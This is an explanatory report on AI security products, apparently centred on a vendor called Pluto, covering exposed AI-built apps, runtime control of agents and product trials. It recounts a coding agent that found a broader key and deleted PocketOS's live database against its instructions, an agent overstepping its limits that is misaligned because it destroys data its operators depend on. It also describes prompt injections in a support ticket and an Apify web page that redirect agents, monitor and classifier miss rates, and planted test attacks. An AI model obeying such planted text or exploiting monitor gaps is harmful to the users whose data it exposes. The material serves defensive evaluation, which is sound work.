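In this table, the average developer causes almost five times as many risks as the average non-developer, but apps built by non-developers have six times as many risks each as apps built by developers. With different numbers of apps, the last row could show more risks per app for developers instead. Nobody can make this comparison for Pluto's customers until Pluto publishes how many people and apps it monitors in each department.

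Non-developers probably create more problems per app than developers do. Doten and Bahat point out in *When Everyone Becomes a Creator* that professional developers who use AI usually still put their code through review and security checks, while apps from AI builders skip them. Finance may also rank first because of the data it handles. A public page showing customer accounts would count as a serious risk, while a canteen menu with the same public setting would not.

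### What Red Access found

Red Access identified more than 380,000 publicly accessible web assets made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the hosting service Netlify. Press reports disagree about why it singled out about 5,000 of them. Axios describes all 5,000 as containing sensitive corporate data, and Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) repeats this. PPC Land reports that more than 5,000 apps had almost no security and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data.

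Red Access wrote in an article for The Hacker News (2026) that roughly 5,000 of the apps "looked corporate" and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget gives the same breakdown. Axios's count of apps with sensitive data is therefore more than double Red Access's. The 2,000 apps are about 40% of the corporate-looking ones, but only about 0.5% of everything Red Access identified.

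The researchers searched Google and Bing for the platforms' domains together with other terms. Apps that were properly private would not have appeared in the results, so neither percentage is the chance that an employee-built app leaks data, and the 40% is probably too high for employee-built apps in general. The total of 2,000 is probably too low, because the search missed apps on companies' own domains. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, thinks there are thousands more of those.

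It is also unclear how much of the data was real. Axios verified several exposed apps itself, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Wired confirmed that several apps were online but couldn't be certain their data was real. Wix, which owns Base44, said that anyone can easily fake an app with realistic data, and that two of Wired's examples looked like test sites or contained AI-generated data.

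Red Access says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that the apps had exposed data. Those confirmations are strong evidence for the apps they cover but fairly weak evidence for the other 1,900 or so. Red Access also sells a product for this problem. But even if most of the 2,000 apps held only test data, several hundred companies could still have had a leak like the one in Bahat's example.

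### Whether the platforms share the blame

Lovable responded that it gives users the tools to build securely, but configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public apps are supposed to be accessible and that users can change the setting with one click. Base44 also said the exposures were a user's choice, not a flaw in its platform.

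The platforms are right that a public app isn't evidence of a security flaw. Many people use these tools to make public websites, and a platform can't always tell a product page from an internal report. The platforms also had fair complaints about how Red Access reported the problem. Lovable and Base44 said they hadn't received the web addresses they needed to investigate, and Masad said Red Access gave Replit less than 24 hours before going to the press.

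Their argument is much weaker wherever apps are public by default, because users who never see the setting haven't chosen to make their apps public. Base44 said that users have to turn off its controls deliberately, which suggests that its apps may start out protected and that the criticism may not apply equally to every platform. Futurism accepts that users have some responsibility, but objects that the same companies advertise that anyone can create software by describing it. A company that sells to people without security training can expect them to miss security settings.

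Amazon's cloud storage had a similar problem years ago, when customers including Verizon left private files open to the public. Many security specialists partly blamed Amazon's confusing settings. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new storage by default. AI app builders could also keep new apps private by default and ask before publishing whether the app is for everyone or only for colleagues.

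None of this changes the employer's duty to its customers. If the finance app exposed personal data covered by the GDPR, the employer would normally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Lovable's default setting wouldn't exempt the employer from this requirement.

### Flaws in AI-written code

An app with the right visibility setting can still have insecure code. Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, tested 100 AI models on 80 coding tasks in 2025. The models produced insecure code 45% of the time, and newer or larger ones did no better, according to ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them*. Veracode picked the tasks, so the 45% isn't the share of flawed code in an ordinary app. The models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

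Thoughtworks cites a 2026 figure that 25% of AI-generated code has confirmed vulnerabilities. It doesn't describe the test behind that figure, so the lower number isn't evidence that AI-generated code has become more secure since Veracode's test.

Apiiro, another security company, found that developers who use AI shipped code three to four times faster and produced security findings at about ten times the rate, TechTarget reports. If they also wrote three to four times as much code, it had about two and a half to three times as many findings per line. A finding is only a scanner's alert, though, and some will be false alarms.

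Escape, a security testing company, examined apps that people had already published with Lovable, Base44 and Bolt. In October 2025 it reported more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities and hundreds of exposed secrets in over 5,600 apps, according to The Next Web's *Escape raises $18M to replace pen-testers with AI agents*. That is about one high-impact vulnerability for every three apps. TechTarget gives the number of apps as 1,400, which would make the rate four times as high. Both rates are averages, so some apps may have had a dozen of these vulnerabilities and many others none.

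Better models should reduce flaws in the code, but they won't automatically solve the problem in Bahat's example. A model can write faultless code for a customer dashboard even if nothing in its input indicates that only the finance department should see it. The model would have to prompt the employee to specify who should have access, or the platform would have to keep the dashboard private until the employee chose to share it.

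### Repairing an exposed app

The inventory methods for add-ons often miss these apps, since an employee can build one in a browser tab and the platform hosts it. Red Access warns that software for tracking cloud services tends to list all the apps on a platform as one approved supplier. It recommends asking employees what they have built and telling them that the purpose is to make a list, not to audit them. TechTarget also suggests checking card statements for subscriptions and looking for accounts registered with company email addresses. A company could also use Red Access's search method and look for its own name on the platforms' domains.

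In *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding*, Zeltser doubts that employees will register apps on their own and prefers automatic discovery. Companies should probably use both employee surveys and automatic discovery. A survey can reveal an app that someone built on a personal laptop, which Pluto's device management data wouldn't cover, and automatic searches can find apps built after the survey.

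If a search turns up the finance app, the security team should make it private at once and save any access logs, which will help show whether outsiders opened it. The app then needs a named owner, usually the employee who built it or the head of the department. Zeltser recommends recording who built each app and when they last updated it, and reviewing the app when that person changes jobs or leaves. Otherwise the finance department may come to depend on a tool that nobody can repair.

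Next, the owner or a developer adds a login, preferably through the company's sign-on system so that employees lose access when they leave. The app has to check the login whenever it sends data, because hiding a page from strangers doesn't protect the data behind it. Most users also shouldn't be able to change records or add administrators.

The developer then moves any access keys from the browser code to a server, and cancels and replaces the old ones, as after the exposure of an MCP server. The new keys should give access only to the data the app needs. Tom Levi of the security company CYE told TechTarget that employees may connect an entire folder when the tool needs only five fields. The finance app might need each customer's region, contract value and renewal date, but not names or payment details. If the app already holds a copy of the full customer list, someone also has to delete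 the extra columns.

Only then can the company decide whether to approve or retire the app. Zeltser suggests basic support for low-risk apps and help from security or IT specialists for those that handle sensitive data. Retiring an app means taking down its page, deleting its stored data and cancelling its keys.

If Pluto can cut off a running app's access to sensitive information, as in The Jerusalem Post's example, that could limit the damage while the owner fixes the app. It would only protect data the app fetches from company systems, not data the employee had already uploaded to the platform, such as a customer list.

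### Banning the tools or providing a place to build

Levi argues that banning AI tools, which looks simpler than repairing apps one by one, usually pushes the activity into places the security team can't see. Doten and Bahat agree that employees will find workarounds. Zeltser cites a 2026 report by Retool in which 60% of respondents had built software outside IT oversight in the past year. Retool sells a platform for building internal apps, and Pluto needs customers who allow AI tools, so both benefit from the argument against bans. None of these sources compares companies that banned AI tools with companies that didn't.

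Whether a ban reduces leaks depends on how many apps it prevents and how much riskier the remaining ones are. If employees built 200 apps a year on an approved platform and 2% of them exposed sensitive data, there would be four leaks. If a ban prevented 90% of those apps but a fifth of the remaining 20 leaked data, there would still be four leaks, and the company would have lost 180 potentially useful apps. A stricter ban could result in fewer leaks, especially at a company that controls every computer its employees use.

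An approved platform is safer only if the company sets it up well. Apps should start out private and use the company's login, and the platform should automatically check them for exposed keys and unsafe components before they are published. Thoughtworks gives its AI tools a file of security rules at the start of each session, but warns that the AI can ignore or misunderstand them, so automatic checks still have to block unsafe code. Some platforms are adding their own protections. Replit had recently released two security products, Security Agent and Auto-Protect, when the Red Access findings came out.

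Approval also has to be quick. Under30CEO recommends a short form and an answer within a couple of days, because employees will skip a process that takes weeks. Doten and Bahat's proposed rule avoids much of the waiting by letting employees build internal tools freely but connect them only to non-sensitive systems until the tools pass a security review. A company can enforce much of this rule by requiring an administrator to approve every new connection to its customer database, whichever platform the employee uses.

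Some blocking is still sensible. Red Access found phishing sites on Lovable's domain that imitated Bank of America, FedEx and other brands. A company that allows every address on that domain could let those sites through, so it should approve its own apps' addresses individually.

Even with these rules, an employee who is allowed to export the customer list can upload it to an AI builder at home. The company can reduce that risk by limiting who can export the list and how many records they can export at once.

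## Monitoring agents and stopping harmful actions

Limits on exports restrict both employees and agents, but they can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its work. Runtime control is meant to prevent such misuse. It checks an action after the AI model has chosen it but before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or makes the agent ask the user.

Pluto bases this decision on the prompts, commands and permissions it gathers. It can block a single tool, skill or MCP action, according to Software Analyst's *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, a market study prepared with vendors it covers.

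### One request, step by step

Suppose the support manager has told her agent to send the standard apology to everyone who complained about a late parcel. One complaint, from the stranger in the earlier example, contains a planted instruction to reveal the names and addresses of the customers who received the last ten refunds. The agent has looked up the refunds and written the reply, but hasn't sent it yet.

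If the agent is Claude Code, it can pause before each action to run a hook. It gives the hook a short record that includes the name of the tool, its exact input and the location of a file with the conversation so far, according to jaan-to. Here the tool is "send reply", and the input is the ticket number and the text with the ten addresses. The conversation file shows what the manager originally asked for.

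The record doesn't show what her access key allows, so the control has to look that up in the inventory. The key can read every department's refunds and write to any customer, so a mistake could do serious damage.

The control applies fixed rules first because they are fast and predictable. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in rules check for forbidden actions first, then for actions that need the user's confirmation. Pluto Security's *Rule The AI Atmosphere* gives the example of requiring approval when finance employees' scripts use a payment service. Fixed rules like these don't settle the support manager's case, because her agent is supposed to send replies.

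A small AI model therefore has to compare the action with the task. She asked for a standard apology, and this reply contains ten other people's addresses. The model only has to detect that nothing in her request requires those addresses. It doesn't have to find the planted instruction or determine that an attacker wrote it.

The hook then returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". "Deny" is the right answer here, and the agent can still send the ordinary apology. "Ask" makes more sense for something unusual that she may have wanted, such as closing 200 tickets at once. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook's "deny" holds even if the user has switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, but its "allow" can't override a rule that forbids the action.

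By this point, the refund lookup has already gone through because reading refunds looked harmless. A control that judges each action separately can miss a harmful series of ordinary steps. According to Software Analyst, Pluto treats the prompts, commands and MCP calls in a session as one event, which should make such a series easier to detect.

### What runs on the employee's computer

Pluto calls its product "agentless" because it installs no monitoring program of its own. However, this hook runs on the manager's laptop, and some reports describe small AI models that evaluate actions on the device. According to Software Analyst, Pluto adds hooks to coding agents where the customer's existing systems aren't enough.

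Adding a hook can take only a change to a settings file. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* describes a competing control that works this way and also has "no agent to install". The hook still adds work on the laptop, because it has to start a program or contact a server before each action.

A model on the device also has to be stored there, and some program has to run it. Software Analyst describes on-device models at Ent, Bold and a third startup, Origin, all of which install their own software. Its profile of Pluto mentions no such model. If Pluto does use one, the term "agentless" is hard to justify, no matter whose software starts the model. A buyer can check by comparing the files and active programs on a test laptop before and after setting up Pluto.

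Bold says running the model on the laptop avoids the cost, delay and privacy concerns of sending everything to the cloud, according to Globes' *Israeli startup Bold Security raises $40m* (2026). The Next Web's *The team that built Microsoft’s Security Copilot just raised $100M* describes Ent's similar bet that small models on the device can make prevention work. But the model uses memory and battery power, and one small enough for an ordinary laptop will probably misjudge some cases that a larger one would get right.

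The agentless design makes setup quick. Pluto says it can connect a company with more than 80,000 employees in about 30 minutes. But Software Analyst warns that such products depend on other vendors' systems, which may limit how often the products can request data. It also warns that a slow or missing network connection can prevent an immediate response. It recommends installing software on the computers that most need fast containment.

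Hooks also exist only where the maker of an AI tool provides them. If the support manager uses a chatbot in her browser, Pluto needs another source of activity data. For Claude Enterprise accounts, it can collect activity through a connection that Anthropic offers for compliance teams. Pluto presents this as a way to monitor use. A record that arrives after an action can help an investigation but can't stop the action.

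The company also has to stop employees from removing the check. In Claude Code, users can't switch off hooks that an administrator manages centrally, according to Armadillo. Legit Security, which sells a control for coding agents, argues that users can easily remove products built as editor extensions. Legit's own product has protection against tampering by users, attackers and the agents themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Legit Security VibeGuard 2.0 brings endpoint security and real-time guardrails* (2026).

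### A web page that chose the agent's next step

Pluto's research on Apify shows that a bad action can be hard to recognise. Apify runs thousands of cloud-based tools for collecting data from websites, and its official MCP server has more than 100,000 monthly users. Pluto asked an agent to read one page through this server. The agent fetched the page and read the stored result, which contained a planted instruction. It then used the same tool, through the user's Apify account, to fetch a second address that the page's author had chosen.

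That second request, which nobody had asked for, happened in all eight of Pluto Security's controlled trials. With so few trials, the true rate for this setup could be as low as about 63%, and Pluto says reliability varied across models and prompts. Pluto also got an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to make tool calls chosen by the attacker, so the weakness isn't limited to one assistant.

The demonstration showed that a page could determine where the agent went next, but it did not include data theft. Theft would also require sensitive information in the conversation, perhaps from an earlier step or another connected system. The Apify account can also start and stop cloud jobs, so an attacker might be able to waste paid computing time or interrupt a company's data collection.

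A rule about tools would not have helped, because the wanted and unwanted requests used the same tool and account. The control would have needed to distinguish the first address, which came from the user, from the second, which came from the page. Pluto recommends recording where each part of a request came from and asking for confirmation when outside text introduces a new destination.

Checking where an agent got a web address isn't enough to tell good requests from bad ones. If an analyst asks an agent to read a report and check its sources, every address the agent visits next will come from the report. The control must also take into account the analyst's request, which makes those visits legitimate, and whether the agent is about to send anything private. Without this information, it would either constantly interrupt ordinary research or let attacks through.

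Apify closed Pluto's report and called the problem "probably unsolvable" for autonomous agents. It said users could restrict the agent's environment, approve every action or accept the risk. Its position is reasonable, because no change to its server can guarantee that someone else's AI model will ignore text on a page. But Apify sells access to both the open web and authenticated tools, and it could still make it easier to keep the two apart. Pluto also found two more conventional flaws. Apify fixed one and removed the tool that contained the other.

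### Why text from other people matters

Pluto also found that 82% of MCP installations in its customers' data were on servers that normally bring in text written by somebody else, such as emails, support tickets, search results or software documentation. (The share of exposed servers without a login is also 82%, by coincidence.) Most of this text is harmless, so the figure measures the opportunity for attacks rather than actual attacks.

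The figure matters because an attacker may only need to get an agent to read some text, as in the ticketing example. Banning servers that read outside text would remove most of what employees use MCP for, so companies have to limit what the agent can do after reading that text.

Security researcher Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Pluto Security reports that 97% of installations send data off the machine and 31% can reach code or data. If the 31% figure reasonably approximates the share with access to private data, between 10% and 31% of installations have all three properties on their own, depending on how much the groups overlap.

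The share of agents with the combination is probably higher, because one agent can use several servers. An email server might supply the hostile text, a database server the private data, and a browser server a way to send that data out. A company that reviews each server separately could approve all three without noticing that together they give an agent the combination.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

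Agents can also cause serious damage without an attacker. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent for a routine task in the company's test environment. The agent ran in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

The agent came across an access key that didn't work and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single command removed the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

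On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from Crane's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct newer reservations from payments and emails. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports 30 hours of chaos. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the volume they were meant to protect and offered no way to limit a key's permissions. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the company also kept separate disaster backups and that the deletion only made the backups in the volume look unavailable. He adds that keys with narrower permissions existed, but admits that Railway didn't make the right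 choice obvious. The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups, but it did little to help a rental office that needed its bookings that Saturday.

The agent had written instructions not to take destructive actions unless asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but the episode shows that written instructions can fail even with a leading model.

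A runtime control would have needed separate information that the volume held live data, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. Information that the key came from an unrelated file and that Crane hadn't asked for any deletion would also have helped. Any of these facts would have been a good reason to stop and ask.

A simple rule might also have worked. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", so a rule requiring confirmation for every deletion at the hosting company would have caught it. A narrower rule could easily have missed it. For example, a sample hook in Anthropic's documentation blocks a common command for deleting folders, but the PocketOS agent sent its request over the internet.

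### How well people and automatic checks work

Requiring the user's approval is less safe than it seems because people soon approve out of habit. Users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, Hyrax reports.

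An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and its blocking rate didn't fall as sessions went on. The classifier is part of auto mode, which lets Claude Code decide whether most actions need to stop. Auto mode has been the default for individual and team plans since August 2026, but Enterprise customers still have to turn it on.

Published results for auto mode also include tests from its launch in March. An action is "overeager" when the agent goes beyond what the user asked, as happened at PocketOS.

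| Test of auto mode | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic tasks | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% missed by the classifier, 86% by people |

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* warns that the sample of real overeager actions is small. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also has an interest in these results, because it sells Claude Code and benefits when the tool runs for hours without interruption. Still, the gap between the classifier and the human testers is too large for small differences in the test to explain.

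People can still be a useful safeguard despite these results. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, so they do object when a question deserves their attention. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", as quoted by Resilient Cyber. Users are more likely to answer carefully when they are rarely asked for approval, which is a good argument for blocking clear cases automatically. False alarms weaken this safeguard because they train users to click through prompts without reading them.

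Auto mode uses two stages to keep false alarms low. According to gu-log (2026), the first wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second reduces this to 0.4%. The company has to specify for the classifier which websites, code repositories and cloud systems belong to it. By default, only the current code project counts as internal, so the classifier may treat the company's own database as external.

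The classifier doesn't receive the results that tools return, such as the text of a web page. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains that this prevents hidden instructions in that text from influencing its decision. In the Apify case, its input would show that the user asked for one address and the agent requested another, but not that the second address came from the first page, so it might classify the attack as ordinary research.

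None of these results applies directly to Pluto, whose model and rules may perform better or worse. They also don't measure how well a detector works against someone trying to evade it. Determined attackers defeat some detectors, so companies shouldn't rely on a detector alone. Even an unskilled attacker can get through by trying repeatedly. A detector that missed 5.7% of hostile actions would let through at least one of ten independent attempts about 44% of the time.

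### Where competing products place the check

Companies that sell runtime control place their checks at different points, which affects what the checks can detect. The blind spots in this table are inferences from how each product works.

| Place of the check | Product | Published delay | What it covers | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | NeuralTrust's TrustGate | none | traffic the company sends through it | local commands and many local MCP servers |
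| Incoming content | AIR | none | instructions, tools and data before the agent uses them | harmful actions without hostile text |
| Beside the running agent | Rein | under 1 millisecond | agents the company builds and runs | AI tools on employees' laptops |
| Before each tool call | Capsule | "low-latency", no figure | Cursor, Claude Code and three business platforms | agents it doesn't support |
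| Simulation of the next step | Tenet | none | agents already in use | live systems that differ from the prediction |

A gateway lets a company apply one set of rules to many agents. But coding agents act on the developer's computer before any network tool can detect what they do, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) that promotes an on-device product. In Pluto's data, 57% of the endpoints with an MCP server run at least one locally. An MCP gateway would also have missed the PocketOS command, which went straight to Railway without using MCP.

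AIR announced $50 million in funding in September 2026 for software that screens material before it reaches an agent's context, the text that the model works from, according to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026). This could have caught the planted text on the Apify page, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent read nothing hostile. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, says in *Partnering with Air* that the company also sells a separate product that monitors agents while they run.

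Rein's software sits beside an agent and monitors the code it runs and the resources it uses. The Paypers reports a case in which the software blocked an agent that had read a hidden instruction in a PDF. Rein calls its design agentless and, in Help Net Security's *Rein Security launches to provide protection inside application production environments*, claims that it adds less than one millisecond of delay. A language model could hardly read and judge a long conversation that quickly, so the figure probably covers simpler checks. The claim is specific enough for a customer to test.

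The delay matters because agents take many steps. If an agent makes 200 tool calls, a half-second check on each call adds 100 seconds to the job, while a one-millisecond check adds 0.2 seconds. Vendors could reduce the wait by using fixed rules for routine actions and a slower model only for risky ones. A customer therefore needs to know the delay for risky actions as well as the average.

Capsule uses small language models, trained for this purpose, to check an agent's actions before they finish. Help Net Security reports that it works with Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow and Salesforce Agentforce as well as the two coding tools, and that it needs no gateway or browser extension. Capsule could have examined the PocketOS command because it supports Cursor, but it would still have needed to find out that the volume held live data.

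Tenet tries to predict an agent's next actions before they reach a live system. The company says it blocked more than ten attempted attacks at one legal-sector customer over six months, CTech reports. Prediction is useful when the harm comes a few steps later, as with the refund lookup. But its accuracy depends on how closely the simulation matches the live system. If Tenet's simulation had also treated the PocketOS volume as part of the test environment, the deletion would have looked safe.

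Bay, which announced $50 million in funding a month after Pluto's launch, perhaps has the design most similar to Pluto's. Bay compares an action with the agent's assigned task and earlier activity, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Comparing actions with tasks is a good idea, but Pluto isn't the only company doing it. Like Pluto, Bay uses the customer's existing security tools, and it has dozens of customers, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Bay raises $50m*.

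### Limiting what an agent can do

Permission limits protect a company even when no monitoring tool detects the problem. If the PocketOS key had worked only for managing web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

These limits take work to set up and maintain. A sandbox, for example, restricts which files and websites an agent can use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Limits that are too tight also stop the agent from doing its job, and employees may then give it a key with broader access to get the work done.

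A company can reduce the problem by using separate agents for reading and acting. One agent reads web pages or strangers' emails but has no access to company systems. The other has that access but never sees the original text. The first should pass on only what the second needs, such as an order number and a date, because a free-form summary could include the planted instruction.

Some actions are also safer if the company can undo them. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours, but the route that the PocketOS agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. If it had been in place on that Friday afternoon in April, Crane would have had until Sunday afternoon to cancel the deletion.

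## Testing such a product before buying it

Many companies can already restrict AI tools through their business subscriptions and security contracts. A buyer should therefore test how much Pluto adds to those controls.

### Controls in Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot

Anthropic's strongest control is for customers on its Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, a company can have every prompt and the conversation so far sent to a security server of its choice. The server returns "allow" or "deny", and the model never receives a denied prompt. The server also checks what tools return, such as the text of a web page, and an extra setting makes it check the agent's actions before they run. This happens on Anthropic's side, so it works across Claude's chat, coding and browser products with nothing to install on laptops.

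Anthropic provides only the connection, so the customer or a security vendor has to run the server and write the rules. The server receives text from attachments but no images, so a screenshot of a customer list would get through. The server can't remove a name from a prompt and allow the rest. The hooks don't cover software that uses Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

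Add-ons need separate settings. By default, anyone using Claude Code can connect any MCP server, and Anthropic doesn't security-audit the servers, even those it lists in its directory. An administrator can instead deploy a fixed set of servers, which blocks most others, but those settings don't apply to every session of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork sessions in the cloud have no device policy to read, according to Anthropic, and Cowork never fetches the Claude Code settings from the online admin console.

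Cowork is on by default, but employees must approve tools that can change data each time they start a new task, unless an administrator relaxes this rule. Anthropic warns that a customer's network limits don't apply to MCP servers or to Cowork's tool for fetching web pages. Security teams can also retrieve records of Cowork and Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, but the feature is still in beta and doesn't cover Claude Code on the web.

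ChatGPT's controls centre on apps, its name for connections to other services. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new apps are generally off in Enterprise workspaces but on in the cheaper Business plan. For many apps, administrators can allow reading but not writing, or make ChatGPT ask before each change. With the second setting, the support manager's assistant could read tickets but would need her approval to send a reply.

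Those approval settings cover only conversations. For ChatGPT's workspace agents, the person who builds the agent decides which actions need approval. Turning off an app can leave behind skills that came with it. On request, OpenAI will stop employees from connecting company accounts to a personal ChatGPT workspace, but this works for only 29 apps and doesn't remove existing connections. According to OpenAI, administrators of Codex, its coding agent, can enforce a list of MCP servers that checks each server's identity as well as its name.

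Microsoft's Purview software can block Microsoft Copilot prompts that contain sensitive data, according to the security company Mint Security. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, is a separate product with its own rules. Its list of permitted MCP servers applies in the Copilot app, the command-line version and VS Code, and GitHub blocks a server if it can't verify the configuration.

### Modules from large security companies

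Palo Alto Networks can supply the security server that Anthropic's hooks require. Palo Alto Networks (2026) says its Prisma AIRS product checks Claude Enterprise prompts for prompt injection and applies the customer's existing data protection rules. Setup mostly means pasting a web address and a key into Claude's settings. According to a sponsored item in the newsletter tl;dr sec, a module in Palo Alto's Cortex Cloud shows the MCP servers and skills on developers' computers and blocks malicious software components. CrowdStrike has a control for Claude Code, and SentinelOne owns Prompt Security.

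A company that uses only Claude Enterprise and already pays Palo Alto has a fairly weak reason to buy Pluto. The case is stronger for a company whose employees use Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Lovable, because each supplier's settings cover only its own product and the security team would have to keep four sets of rules consistent.

Lists of approved servers also don't limit what a server does once it has connected. Qoder, another AI coding tool, says in its documentation that the control doesn't cover a server's file access or network requests after the server passes the check. Pluto says it can restrict dangerous actions even through a trusted server, and a buyer can test that in a trial.

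### Choosing the teams and counting their tools

Before the trial starts, the buyer should switch on the controls it already has and leave them on. Otherwise Pluto will get credit for blocking things that a free setting would have blocked.

About 200 employees would be enough for most of the measurements below. They should include finance, marketing and support staff as well as developers, on both Windows and Mac, and some people who work from home. A trial with only the IT department would probably go well, but the buyer would learn little about the rest of the company. In Europe, the employer has to settle privacy and works council questions before the trial starts, since even a product that only observes may collect prompts.

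Next, the security team needs its own count of the tools on a sample of laptops, and it shouldn't show that count to Pluto. Someone can sit down with each employee and go through settings files, browser extensions, online accounts and any apps the employee has built. This takes perhaps half an hour per person, so a sample of 40 laptops is realistic.

Suppose the team finds 120 tools and add-ons on those laptops, Pluto finds 150, and 100 are on both lists. Pluto has then found 83% of the items on the team's list, and the two lists together contain 170 items. If the two methods miss things independently, the true total is about 180 (120 times 150, divided by 100), so both missed about ten items. The real number is probably higher, because methods that read the same settings files will miss the same tools.

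The 20 items that only the team found deserve a close look. If they are all chatbots in browser tabs, the buyer can plan for that gap, but if they have nothing in common, it is harder to know what else Pluto is missing.

### Planting harmless test items

A real attack may not happen during the trial, and if Pluto missed one, the buyer might never know. The security team therefore has to plant its own test items, such as:

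- a skill that sends invented customer records to a web address the team secretly controls
- a support ticket with hidden instructions to reveal invented refunds
- an MCP server whose tool descriptions change a week after approval
- a public app that contains only made-up customers
- a request to delete a database that holds nothing of value

The test items must behave like real attacks without doing any damage. Pluto could reasonably ignore a test skill that only opens the calculator, or treat one that sends data to the company's own domain as normal, so missing either would prove nothing. The team should write down in advance what it expects Pluto to do with each item, so that nobody can reinterpret a miss afterwards.

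It should also include some harmless tasks that look like attacks, such as a legitimate clean-up job that deletes 200 old files. A product that blocks everything would catch every attack, and only these tasks and ordinary work would show that it blocks legitimate activity too.

Twenty items are too few for a precise result. A product that catches 86% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. With 60 items and no misses, the buyer could be fairly confident that the product catches at least 95% of attacks of this kind. Attackers will try things the team didn't think of, so the rate against real attacks may be lower.

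The Jerusalem Post reports that Pluto combines information from several organisations' endpoints, which might help it recognise an add-on that has already caused trouble elsewhere. New test items can't show this benefit, but the buyer can test for it separately, without installing anything, by giving Pluto the names and versions of add-ons that marketplaces have removed as malicious.

### Observing first, then blocking

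For the first two weeks, Pluto should record what it would have blocked but let everything through. Anthropic's hooks offer this as "shadow mode". The buyer should ask Pluto whether it can do the same for every AI tool it covers. Meanwhile, the security team decides which alarms were justified and adjusts the rules.

Blocking can then start with a few rules and a few people. Anthropic's hooks can check a chosen share of requests and exempt people with certain roles. Mint Security gives 5%, then 50%, then 100% as an example of a gradual rollout. The team should repeat its detection tests at 100%, since at 5% most planted attacks would pass unchecked.

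Observation can't show how much work the product interrupts. With Claude's hooks, each new message carries the whole conversation, so a server that checks all of it will keep refusing new messages until the employee edits or removes the blocked part. One false alarm can stop a long piece of work. The buyer should count abandoned and restarted tasks as well as alarms, and ask employees whether they switched to a personal account to get something done.

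Employees can measure delay by running the same 20 tasks with the product on and off. The team should record the slowest cases as well as the average, since by default Claude waits up to five seconds for an answer from the security server.

The team should also disconnect the product for an hour. With Anthropic's hooks, the customer chooses in advance whether Claude then stops or continues without checks. Either choice can be sensible, but the buyer should know which it has made before the first real outage.

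### How many alarms would be real

Few of the actions agents take are harmful, so even an accurate product can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The product detects 95% of the harmful ones, and each alarm takes ten minutes to review.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
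|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 800 | 9.5 | 1.2% | 135 hours |
| 0.1% | 200 | 9.5 | 4.5% | 35 hours |
| 0.01% | 20 | 9.5 | 32% | 5 hours |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would keep four or five analysts at this company busy all day with alarms that are almost always wrong. The first row uses the rate at which Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked real actions. Auto mode usually lets the agent try another way, so nobody has to review each block, but a security team couldn't investigate every alarm at that rate.

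Even if the product caught all 10 harmful actions, the share of real alarms in the middle row would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 21,000 for half of the alarms to be real. If there were only one harmful action a day, which may be more realistic for many companies, fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would be real at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

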